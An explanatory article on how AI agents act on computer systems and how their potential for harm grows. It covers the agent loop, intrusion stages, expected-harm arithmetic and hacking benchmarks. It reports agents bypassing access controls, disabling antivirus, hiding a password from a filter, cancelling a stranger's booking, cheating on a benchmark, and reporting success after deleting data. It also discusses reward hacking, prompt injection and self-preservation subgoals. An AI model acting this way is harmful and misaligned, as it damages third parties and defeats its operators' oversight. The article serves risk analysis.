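# AI agents that act on and probe computer systems, and how their potential for harm grows

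## What an AI agent is and how it reaches a computer system

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act on a computer and react to what happens. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A chat model returns that text to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent uses the same kind of model but can also run commands, edit files, browse the web and log in to other machines. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, also defines an agent as a model plus the software that equips it with tools. The request covers only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves.

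Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and run servers. The length of the tasks that agents can finish unaided has grown steeply, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The dangers drew wide attention in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were being tested hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot".

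### One request, two systems

Suppose an office worker has lost a spreadsheet and types "find this missing file".

When a worker asks a chat model for help finding a lost file, the model suggests steps such as checking the recycle bin, searching by date, or asking whoever last tidied the shared drive. It may also give a search command to paste. The advice can be wrong, and a bad command can delete files, but nothing changes on the machine until the worker acts on the advice.

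An agent searches the worker's folders for the file, doesn't find it, and sees in an old log that someone moved it to an archive. When the archive returns "access denied", the agent finds a password in a nearby maintenance script and uses it to get in. Its first attempt to copy the file fails, so it loosens the archive's access settings, which opens the archive to the whole office, and then copies the file back. It reports that it has found the file, and the worker is pleased.

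That example is invented, but the security firm Irregular describes a very similar case in *Emergent Cyber Behavior*. The firm built the simulated network of a fictional company and gave agents routine jobs there. One agent had to fetch a document from the internal wiki but was denied access. It studied the wiki's code, found a secret that the programmers had left in it, forged an administrator's pass and retrieved the document. Nobody had mentioned hacking, but a second agent, which was supervising the first, put pressure on it by refusing to accept the access restriction as a reason for failure. In its summary, Irregular says only that such behaviour occurred in "a meaningful fraction of runs", so the test is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

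The stakes outside the laboratory have sometimes been small. Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* describes an Australian who used an agent to book gym classes. He was fourth on a waitlist and asked only whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent reported that it had tested the idea by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, and that the cancellation had gone through.

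### The agent's loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model is the harness (other writers say "scaffold"), and one pass through the loop goes like this:

1. Instruction. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, a list of available tools, a description of what the agent may do, and the folder it is working in.
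2. Model output. The model produces either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as "search the shared drive for this name".
3. Tool call. The harness carries out the request on the actual computer.
4. Result. The harness adds whatever came back, be it a list of files or an error, to the end of the prompt.
5. Next step. The model receives the longer prompt and produces its next output. The loop ends when that output is a message with no tool request in it.

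A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, each depending on earlier results, so the sequence isn't set in advance. When the prompt nears the model's maximum length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which later steps rely on.

The user of such an agent mostly sees its closing message. But as Bolin points out, the agent's main output is often the changes it made on the machine, and the message may not describe them accurately. Paul Cragg, technology chief at the security company NormCyber, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent will sometimes delete data or bypass a control and then report success.

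The harness lets a model act on a computer system and accounts for some of the agent's skill. AISI found that, on a standard set of software problems in late 2024, the best outside harnesses achieved an average success rate almost 40% higher than the best model with only a minimal harness, though the gap has since shown signs of closing. An assessment of what a model can do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

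Permissions are the agent's authorisations to take particular actions, such as running code or making payments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates them from access, meaning the channels through which an agent can affect anything, such as an internet connection. It also matters whether a permission is only stated in the agent's instructions or is technically enforced. In Codex, the prompt describes which folders the agent may write to, whether it has network access and when it must ask the user, and a sandbox (a closed computing environment) restricts the built-in command tool. Tools the user adds from elsewhere run outside that sandbox and must enforce their own limits. Cragg advises putting the limits in the systems the agent connects to, so that it is unable to delete the company's live data, for example, however its instructions are worded.

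Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right of access. A server checks whether a credential is valid, but not whether its holder was supposed to have it. An agent can therefore reach everything its operator gave it access to, plus anything that the credentials it can see will open. Another of Irregular's agents was told to download a file that happened to be malware. When the antivirus program blocked the download, the agent found an administrator's password in a local file, turned off the antivirus and completed the download.

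### The vocabulary of a break-in

Security specialists have names for the stages of an intrusion, and these names apply whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. An intruder might, for example, want a company's customer records.

The intruder begins by *probing*, which means testing the company's systems for information, ways in or weaknesses. Much of this looks like ordinary traffic. An agent looking for a lost file does something similar when it lists folders and tries addresses.

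The easiest way in is with a credential, because a login with a real password raises few alarms. Without one, the intruder needs a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The gym's booking system had one because it never checked whether a reservation belonged to the person cancelling it. An *exploit* is a working method of using a vulnerability. At the gym, one plain request was enough, but many flaws take skilled work to exploit. Few people can do that work, which has probably protected a lot of badly maintained software.

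A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. No fix exists, so even a company that installs every update promptly is exposed. According to OpenAI's own account, quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), its models in the July 2026 test found and used a previously unknown flaw while seeking open internet access. Intruders can also use known flaws, because many owners are slow to install the fix, and the fix itself shows where the flaw was.

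Once inside, the intruder usually has an ordinary user's account and looks for *wider privileges*, ideally an administrator's, which allow reading other people's files and switching off defences. The intruder then tries to *move to other machines*, because the customer records are rarely on the machine that was easy to break into. Credentials stored on one machine often give access to others on the same network.

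A *supply-chain attack* reaches further than any of these, because the intruder plants harmful code in software that the victims then install themselves. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that attempted this during a test in July 2026. It proposed malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

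An agent can pass through several stages in one run, even during a task unrelated to security. To fetch a document, Irregular's wiki agent probed a system, found a vulnerability, exploited it and gained an administrator's privileges.

### Barriers, and how agents come to cross them

Testers put agents in a sandbox to keep their actions from affecting other systems, but a sandbox blocks only the access its builders chose to block. AISI deliberately left its agents internet access so that they could download tools. None of them broke out of the sandbox, but some used that access against real people and organisations.

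*Cyber safeguards* are the refusal training and filters that stop a released model from helping with attacks. Evaluators often switch the filters off to measure the most a model can do, which AISI calls common practice. These tests measure a configuration that ordinary customers cannot get.

*Reward hacking* means earning the score for a task in a way its designers did not intend. A mild example is a coding agent that deletes the failing tests so that the program passes. Infosecurity Magazine lists conditions under which reward hacking is likely to turn into hacking: the intended task is very hard or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agent has a wide range of tools, and harm to others does not lower its score. The missing-file request meets most of these conditions, since the agent succeeds by finding the file and the open archive does not affect its score.

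The fourth step of the loop makes *prompt injection* possible. The harness puts the results of tool calls into the same prompt as the user's instructions, so the model uses the text of any web page or email the agent opens to work out what to do next. An outsider can hide instructions in that page or email, and the agent may follow them. Codex ranks the parts of its prompt by how much weight the model should give them, which helps but does not guarantee that the model will ignore hidden instructions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found documented prompt-injection vulnerabilities in two of the five agents that operate a web browser.

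### Capability and propensity

Whether an agent does damage depends on what it can do and on what it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as its behavioural tendencies. A model can have a capability without the propensity to use it. For example, it may be able to break into a server but never do so unasked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats propensity as how often, and why, a system uses a capability.

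Capability is easier to test than propensity, because an evaluator can set a problem and see whether the agent solves it. Propensity changes with circumstances, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) relies on this to move the same model along a scale from −3 to +3 by changing its standing instructions. Irregular suspects that ordinary phrases, such as ones that tell an agent a task is urgent and must be completed, push agents to get around obstacles they should report.

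Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a chat model's answers about how it would behave as an agent are unlikely to predict what it does when it works as one. They imagine a questionnaire that tells a model it will be replaced tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would instead learn this from one line in an email, surrounded by unrelated material such as a colleague's lunch plans and the fire-safety policy, and it would have a tool for running commands. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

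An agent's tendency to attempt harmful actions and its skill at carrying them out multiply each other's effect. An agent that is too clumsy to use a stolen password does little harm however often it tries, so its record will look clean. A more skilled model with the same tendency will begin to succeed. The agent also needs opportunity, which means someone has to deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access to cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts opportunity as a separate factor when it discusses how people might lose control of AI systems.

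### Three routes to harm

NIST distinguishes three ways an AI agent can harm a computer system. Someone can attack the agent, through hostile data or tampering with the model, and make it go wrong. An uncompromised model can threaten a system through its own behaviour. People can also use agents to carry out cyberattacks, which NIST sets aside as a different subject.

An agent may take *unsanctioned action* on its own, meaning action outside the task or permissions its operator gave it. The gym booking and the forged wiki pass are examples. Nobody involved wanted the harm, and the agent typically starts with access its operator gave it for good reasons. This is most likely to happen during long unattended tasks. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background of a back-and-forth chat, but that the risk rises dramatically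 when someone gives it a hard goal and walks away.

An outsider who wants to cause harm but lacks access to a system may *hijack* an agent that has it, usually by prompt injection. An assistant that reads its owner's email and can also send money is a much more attractive target than a chat model that can do neither.

An attacker may also run agents as tools. Google's threat analysts reported in November 2026 that a Russian-speaking operator had set up agents to compare web software before and after security updates, work out the flaws, and write and launch exploits without human help. A person still built and started the system; the agents worked alone only from finding a flaw to using it. Geekweek's *AI atakuje i wykrada dane bez udziału ludzi* adds that the analysts found victims' stolen data on the operator's server. Until then, attackers had often needed skilled people to steer the models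 or correct their mistakes, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026). Cyber safeguards matter most when attackers use agents this way, but attackers can avoid them by choosing a model that anyone may download and alter. The Singapore Consensus notes that developers cannot effectively safeguard such models against misuse.

Some real cases involve more than one route. In a third Irregular experiment, a malicious user asked two agents to draft a social media post that included a company password. When a filter blocked the post, the agents devised a way to hide the password in the text so that the filter missed it. Irregular presents all its results as arising without adversarial prompting. That description fits the wiki and backup server cases well enough, but it fits this one poorly because the user wanted the leak from the start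 and the agents added the method.

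## The theoretical case that acting raises the stakes

Well before companies were using many AI agents, researchers argued that software able to act would bring new dangers. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) put the argument in a form that later writers adopted. One of its examples was AutoGPT, an early program that chained calls to a language model to carry out a task on someone's computer.

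The paper doesn't try to sort systems into agents and non-agents. It names four characteristics and holds that a system has more agency the more of them it shows, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
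- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning is the degree to which its makers built it to take decisions that depend on one another over time, or to make predictions a long way ahead.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with the task of writing a literature review. Someone using a search engine types the queries, chooses which papers to read and writes the text. A more agentic system produces the review from the topic alone, so the user no longer chooses the papers and may not even have the option. The agent that went looking for a lost spreadsheet had all four characteristics to some degree. The worker gave it no method and read none of its commands before they took effect, and the agent based each attempt on what had just failed.

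Chan and colleagues distinguish agency in this sense from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they work inside the factory and affect only the product, so the researchers call them autonomous but not agentic. They also distinguish agency from bugs. When the spreadsheet agent opened the archive to the whole office, its software was working as built.

Some critics dislike the word "agent" because it seems to shift blame from people to software. Chan and colleagues reply that developers can be responsible for their systems in the same way that an employer can be liable for an employee's actions. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, raises the same complaint in discussing the attack on Hugging Face. She objects to a podcaster's account of agents that formed "civilizations" and sacrificed themselves, and points instead to OpenAI, which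 she says had spotted warning signs months earlier. Her point is fair, but it doesn't undermine the four characteristics, which describe behaviour and don't require a system to feel or want anything.

### Handing over control by degrees

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe five levels of AI agent, each giving the model more control over the program. On the lowest level, the model's text has no effect on what the program does next. On the second, the model picks which branch of the program runs. On the third, it chooses a tool and the inputs to give it, and on the fourth it also decides which steps to take and when to stop. On the highest level, it writes and runs new code. The paper argues that a developer can still limit the damage on the lower four levels, because the developer wrote all the code that the model can call,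 but an agent that writes its own code can create vulnerabilities that nobody foresaw. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year.

The paper bases its claim that risk rises with each level of autonomy on a reading of research, product descriptions and marketing, and on judgments about how more autonomy would affect fourteen values such as privacy and accuracy. The reasoning is orderly but includes no measurements. The paper's proposed limit, which is to stop short of full autonomy, has also become hard to apply. OpenAI's Codex routinely writes and runs new code, which puts it at the highest level. But the paper also defines full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", and Codex has a sandbox, so whether such an agent counts as fully autonomous depends on how good the sandbox is.

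Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the worst dangers from AI come from agency. They say agency depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, conscious but completely paralysed, may be very intelligent and still have no affordances. An internet connection gives an AI system many affordances, since a chief executive could now do the whole job online.

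They then argue that catastrophe is possible because some subgoals, such as staying switched on or gaining control over one's surroundings, are useful for almost any final goal. An agent much more capable than people might therefore deceive or disable anyone who could stop it, even without malice. They say nobody knows how likely this is, but argue for precaution because the outcome could be as bad as human extinction. The argument depends on agents keeping to a goal across very different situations and having abilities far beyond those of today's systems. The more modest claim that acting makes failures on ordinary computers more harmful doesn't depend on either condition.

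Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They admit that someone could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results. Codex runs essentially the same loop. Agency is easy to add to a capable model, so a developer who leaves it out can't count on others to do the same.

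### How acting makes failures worse

An agent's mistake takes effect without a person checking it first. Mitchell and colleagues recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the error only by comparing one warning system with another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who are sceptical of catastrophic predictions about AI, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that having a person approve every action seldom works. They say it gives up most of the benefit of automation, so the person either starts approving actions without reading them or loses out to a less careful competitor. If they are right, anyone who uses agents for long tasks will have to do without that check most of the time.

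Some actions also can't be undone. A deleted folder can be restored only if there is a backup, and a leaked medical record can't be replaced the way a leaked password can. Paul Cragg of NormCyber told ITPro that companies should require human approval for anything irreversible, and listed deletions, payments, changes to access and messages to outsiders. That is much less work than approving everything, but someone has to know in advance which actions are irreversible. For example, opening an archive to the whole office looks easy to reverse, but closing it again doesn't remove any copies colleagues have already made.

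An agent also inherits its user's permissions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that with these it could delete files, impersonate the user on social media or spend money from a stored card without setting off any warning. An agent connected to a bank account to make shopping easier could also empty it. Most people have far more access than any one task requires. Security specialists recommend "least privilege", which means giving each user or program only the access its work needs. Cragg would give every agent its own account, with permissions that last no longer than the task.

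An agent's speed matters because people need time to notice a problem. Suppose an agent issues a command every five seconds and its supervisor checks it once an hour. If it goes wrong just after one check, it will have issued about 720 commands by the next. An automatic cut-off can react as fast as the agent acts, but only to the danger signs that someone thought to program into it.

Agents running on the same model can share a flaw, so a thousand of them may well make the same odd mistake on the same afternoon, which even two employees seldom do. Chan and colleagues mention an older kind of system with a similar effect, a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States, although each rent it set mattered little on its own. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a misbehaving agent in control of almost every consumer device might destroy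 data on a catastrophic scale, though they think the real problem there is letting one company control so many devices.

The remaining mechanism makes harmful acts more frequent as well as more damaging. When nobody specifies how to reach a goal, the agent searches for a way, and its search includes methods nobody thought to forbid. Chan and colleagues consider this part of such systems' commercial appeal, since a wider search can find better solutions than a person would. They give the example of AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a move that at first seemed confusing. An agent searching in this way can also treat an "access denied" message as another problem to solve. Kumari, in *Decoded*, quotes OpenAI's description of its models in the July 2026 test as "hyperfocused" on finding other ways to get the answers. Olson says the company's investigation pointed to reward hacking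 and extreme persistence on difficult tasks, as one would expect from the theory.

### Expected harm as a product

These mechanisms affect different quantities, and it helps to write the quantities out separately:

*expected harm = occasions × chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × damage × share not stopped or reversed*

An occasion can be a run or a single action, as long as the unit stays the same throughout. An attempt is any harmful action the agent starts, whether by mistake or as a means to its goal. Damage is the average loss from a successful attempt if nobody intervenes. The last factor is the fraction of that loss that remains after people have stopped and repaired what they could.

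Running more copies of an agent creates more occasions for harm, and an agent that treats obstacles as problems to solve is more likely to attempt something harmful. Generous permissions make the attempt more likely to succeed and the damage larger. Speed, irreversible acts and the lack of a human reader mainly affect how much of the damage remains. Bengio and colleagues stress the difference between how likely a harmful event is and how severe it would be. The chances of an attempt and of its success are part of likelihood, while the damage and how much of it remains are part of severity.

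Multiplying averages gives the right answer only when the factors are unrelated, and often they aren't. Suppose nine incidents each do $1,000 of damage, 90% of which can be repaired, while one more destroys the backups and does $1 million of damage, none of which can be repaired. The average damage is $100,900 and the average share left unrepaired is 19%, which multiply to about $19,000 of unrepaired damage per incident. The true average is about $100,000, because the most damaging incident was also the hardest to repair.

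#### Small chances over many actions

Suppose one action in 100,000 is harmful and a task takes 200 actions. The chance that all 200 are harmless is 0.99999^200, or about 99.8%. Each task therefore carries about a 0.2% risk of at least one harmful action, which most managers would probably accept.

If a company runs 1,000 such tasks, its agent takes 200,000 actions. The company should expect two harmful acts on average, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the agent could commit no more than about one harmful act in 20 million actions. The rate assumed for these tasks is invented to illustrate the arithmetic. Measured rates should be sought in controlled tests of conduct.

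The 86% figure also depends on failures being independent of one another, which isn't true of copies of one model. Suppose the flaw appears only in rare circumstances, perhaps after a faulty update, and then causes one harmful act in each of 100 tasks at once. If the average is still two harmful acts per 1,000 tasks, such a batch will occur about once in every 50,000 tasks. A company running 1,000 tasks then has only about a 2% chance of seeing any harm, but if it does, it will see 100 incidents at once.

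A clean record is weaker evidence of safety when failures come in batches. If failures are independent, only about 14% of companies would get through 1,000 tasks unharmed at this rate, so a clean record is some evidence that the true rate is lower. If failures come in batches, 98% of companies would have a clean record at the same rate. One advantage of a shared flaw is that a single repair can remove it from every copy.

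#### Rising skill and falling attempts

Suppose agents try to get past an access restriction in 10 of every 1,000 runs. If 1% of the attempts succeed, there is one break-in per 10,000 runs. A more skilled model that tries equally often but succeeds 30% of the time causes 30. Expected harm has risen thirtyfold, but a developer who counted only attempts would see no change.

Suppose the developer also trains the new model to make a tenth as many attempts, or one in every 1,000 runs. Break-ins are still three times as common as with the old model. Attempts would have to fall thirtyfold, to one in 3,000 runs, to keep harm where it was. And if customers give the new model ten times as many tasks because it is more useful, the threefold rise becomes thirtyfold again.

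This effect has a limit, because a success rate can't go above 100%. A 1% rate can grow a hundredfold, but a 30% rate can only a little more than triple. Once agents succeed at most of what they attempt, further increases in harm have to come from more attempts, more deployment, worse damage or weaker defences. Tests of hacking ability measure how often real models succeed.

### Kinds of damage

The damage factor covers losses of very different sorts, some much easier to repair than others.

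| Kind of damage | Example | What repair involves |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed data | An agent deletes a live database | Restoring a backup that the agent couldn't reach |
| Exposed secrets | A company password appears in a public post | Changing the password; published personal records stay published |
| Unauthorised access | An agent forges an administrator's pass | Closing the hole and checking everything behind it |
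| Money lost | An agent empties a linked bank account | A refund, if the bank or seller agrees |
| People deceived | Fake identities press a programmer to accept code | Telling the people concerned and undoing what they did as a result |
| Harmful code spread | Other companies install a tampered program | Finding and cleaning every affected machine |
| Oversight weakened | An agent turns off the antivirus program | Turning it back on; nobody may know what happened meanwhile |

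One kind of harm often leads to another. Mitchell and colleagues describe a hijacked agent that sends confidential information to an attacker, who then uses it to damage the owner's finances or reputation and to pick the next victims. Weakened oversight may cause no immediate harm, but it makes later damage less likely to be stopped. Unauthorised access can also look harmless if the agent only reads one document and leaves, but the owner still has to find out whether it did anything else.

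Some harm can't be traced to a particular incident. Chan and colleagues worry about delayed effects spread over a whole society, in which each decision looks trivial and only the total does damage, as with the rents. The product is a poor measure of these effects because calculating it starts with counting attempts. It also requires all losses to be in one unit, and there is no obvious way to convert a drained bank account and a published medical record into the same unit.

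### Objections to the argument

#### Older programs already acted at machine speed

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses worms, which copy themselves from one computer to the next and caused billions of dollars of damage long before language models existed. Defenders coped by improving operating systems, installing fixes sooner, testing software automatically and paying people who reported flaws. For years, automated tools have found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download the tools, and defenders got more out of them than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems.

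The two authors acknowledge that this did not go smoothly. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from attackers who use AI.

Speed and copying are old dangers, so the case against agents can't rest on those alone. Agents can also choose each step based on the result of the last. A worm uses the methods its author gave it, so a fix that blocks those methods stops every copy, whereas an agent that finds one way in closed can look for another. A worm also has to break in, while an agent working as an office assistant starts inside the network with a valid password. How much an agent's adaptability adds to the danger still depends on its skill.

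#### Ordinary security and slow adoption will limit the damage

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that an AI system's power over its surroundings limits what it can do, and that people can restrict that power however capable the model becomes. Most of the methods are familiar from engineering, such as least privilege, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and reversible changes. They also expect companies to want these controls, because badly controlled AI will make too many errors to be worth buying. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. Among the factors in the product, controls reduce success, damage and how much of the damage remains, while slow adoption limits the number of occasions until the controls are ready.

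AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals have been slow to adopt AI tools for predicting sepsis, for example, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. This is good evidence about chat models but weaker evidence about agents that can change a hospital's records, because someone has to give those agents access. Even so, an employee can often give an agent their own access without asking anyone. Attackers have even less reason to wait, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note in their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption.

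The argument from market forces is weakest when somebody else bears the loss. According to the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, safety was once so poor in mines, steamboats and meatpacking plants because companies could push the costs of accidents onto other people until regulation stopped them. An agent that breaks into another company's servers also shifts costs, since that company has to pay for repairs while the agent's operator may get a finished task.

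Both sides can cite the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026 the two sceptics argued in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that known methods of control would have prevented the attack and that OpenAI had failed to take adequate precautions. But they also write that security for AI agents "is not a solved problem", and that control will keep up with growing capabilities only if companies invest enough in it. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. Zack Korman of Embroidery told ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs and still didn't catch any of the attack. A well-funded AI company therefore had effective controls available and didn't use them, which makes it hard to assume that a small business with a new coding agent will do better. The sceptics' objection shows that people can limit the damage, but it is much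 less certain that they will.

#### More capable agents may make fewer mistakes

A better model is less likely to confuse the live database with the test copy, and such accidents probably cause much of the harm that clumsy agents do. Mitchell and colleagues agree that autonomy becomes more useful when a system is accurate, but warn that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is right most of the time. Users who have seen a hundred good results may stop checking and grant wider permissions, so the next failure does more harm.

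Greater skill also makes an attempt to get round an access restriction more likely to work, and such an attempt isn't a mistake of this kind either. Bengio and colleagues expect capability to raise both the probability and the severity of a loss of control, since an AI system needs considerable ability to escape control and a more capable one could do more damage afterwards. They add that vagueness in a safety instruction matters more when a system can use more computing power to plan, because it is then more likely to find a plan that follows the instruction's wording but defeats its purpose.

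The invented figures from earlier show how the two effects might balance. Suppose that in 10,000 runs an old model causes 20 accidents and one break-in. Its more skilled successor causes only two accidents, but if it attempts break-ins as often as the old model did, it also causes 30 break-ins, so the harm is greater and of a worse kind. If training has cut attempts tenfold, the new model causes two accidents and three break-ins, and total incidents fall from 21 to five. The new model is then safer unless a break-in does more than nine times as much damage as an accident.

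## Controlled tests of hacking ability

The success rates of 1% and 30% in the earlier arithmetic were illustrations. To measure real ones, evaluators set up a computer system, tell an agent to attack it and count how often the attack works. Because the agent is told to attack, these tests measure its capability and provide little evidence about what it would do unasked.

Scores have risen fast. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

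### Three kinds of test

The simplest design is a single challenge known as capture the flag. The evaluators hide a short string of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the agent has to exploit the weakness to read it. A program checks the string the agent submits, so nobody has to judge the attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI suite of 71 of these challenges, in areas such as web applications and cryptography. Each model gets five runs at each challenge, and its score is the share of runs that end with the right flag. The agent learns whether it has succeeded but gets no hints about partial progress.

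Capture-the-flag challenges are puzzles designed to be solvable, while other benchmarks use vulnerabilities from real software. CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses about 1,500 flaws that people had already found and fixed in open-source projects. The agent gets the code from before the fix and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. It passes if the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one, which is good evidence that it triggered the right flaw.

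An intruder needs more than a crash to get into a system. ExploitGym tests the next stage of an attack, in which the agent has to turn a flaw into a working exploit. In Google DeepMind's comparison of Gemini 4 with other models, ExploitGym scores range from 34.5% to 54.8%. OpenAI's agents cheated on this benchmark in July 2026. Both benchmarks use real flaws, which makes them more realistic than planted puzzles, but many of the fixes are public, and a model may have seen some of them in training.

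Cyber ranges test whether an agent can put these skills together. In AISI's range The Last Ones, the agent starts with a foothold in a simulated company network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack takes 32 steps, including finding the other machines, stealing credentials and moving across the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The evaluators record how many steps the agent completes as well as whether it reaches the end, so they can learn from incomplete runs. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

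### From pass rates to a time horizon

Pass rates are hard to compare across years because evaluators have to add harder tasks as models master the old ones. A time horizon avoids this problem by placing every task on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR, a research non-profit, developed the method for general software tasks, and AISI applies it to hacking.

The evaluators first need a human time for every task. As AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains, the institute timed experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. They then run the model several times on each task and fit a curve on which success becomes less likely as the human time gets longer. The usual choice is a logistic curve, which can be written as

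*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)*

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the time at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how sharply success falls off. Suppose *h* is 60 minutes and *b* is 1. The model then succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is an hour but its 80% horizon is only 15 minutes, so two published horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate.

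AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to AISI's testing set-up and to tasks like those in its suite. The 16 minutes indicates how difficult the tasks are for a person, and the agent may take much more or less time.

The method gives a precise estimate only if the model fails some of the tasks. If a model solves nearly everything, its success rate never visibly drops, and many different curves fit the results almost equally well. This happened to AISI in spring 2026. Only six of its tasks took experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same with five of them. AISI could still say that both models had long horizons, but the upper ends of its error ranges became very large.

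### How fast the horizon has grown

In its first published estimate, from November 2025, AISI said the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had doubled about every eight months. The length at which models succeeded 50% of the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI described eight months as an upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter.

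In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, this time at an 80% success rate. Doubling every eight months multiplies the horizon by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. Over two years the factors would be 8 and about 34.

The later estimate starts in late 2024, when developers began to release models trained to reason step by step, and so leaves out the slower period before that. The gap between the two estimates therefore doesn't mean that progress doubled in speed between November and February. AISI also left models out one at a time to check whether the result depended on any one of them. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth by a factor of about 7.6 and 5.3 per year, respectively.

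Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Two models are too few to settle that, particularly when both are near the limit of what the tasks can measure.

AISI calculated that METR's 80% horizon for general software work had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included. This is similar to the trend in hacking, which makes it less likely that the hacking trend results only from AISI's choice of tasks. But METR has also reached the limit of what its tests can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

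### What a larger budget buys

All of AISI's figures from February and May depend on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. A token here is a small piece of text, often a short word or part of one, not a login token. Agents use tokens quickly because the harness resends the earlier steps to the model on each loop. Evaluators set a limit to keep tests affordable and make models comparable.

How well models do on hacking tasks depends heavily on their token budget. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular gave older and newer models much larger budgets. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even so, a run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and always less than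 $60.

A low token limit lowers agents' scores most on the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) reports that the number of tokens an agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a person needed. Agents needed thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. An agent on a long task can run out of tokens while it is still making progress, and the evaluators record a failure. No model that AISI tested had finished The Last Ones on fewer than 30 million tokens.

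When AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the 80% horizon of the best models rose from about two hours to about 14. The trend over the previous year also became about 60% steeper, which would shorten a four-month doubling time to two and a half months. The 14-hour figure should be treated with some caution because AISI said in May that the longest task in its suite was 12 hours. If that was still true in July, the estimate is an extrapolation beyond any task the models had attempted.

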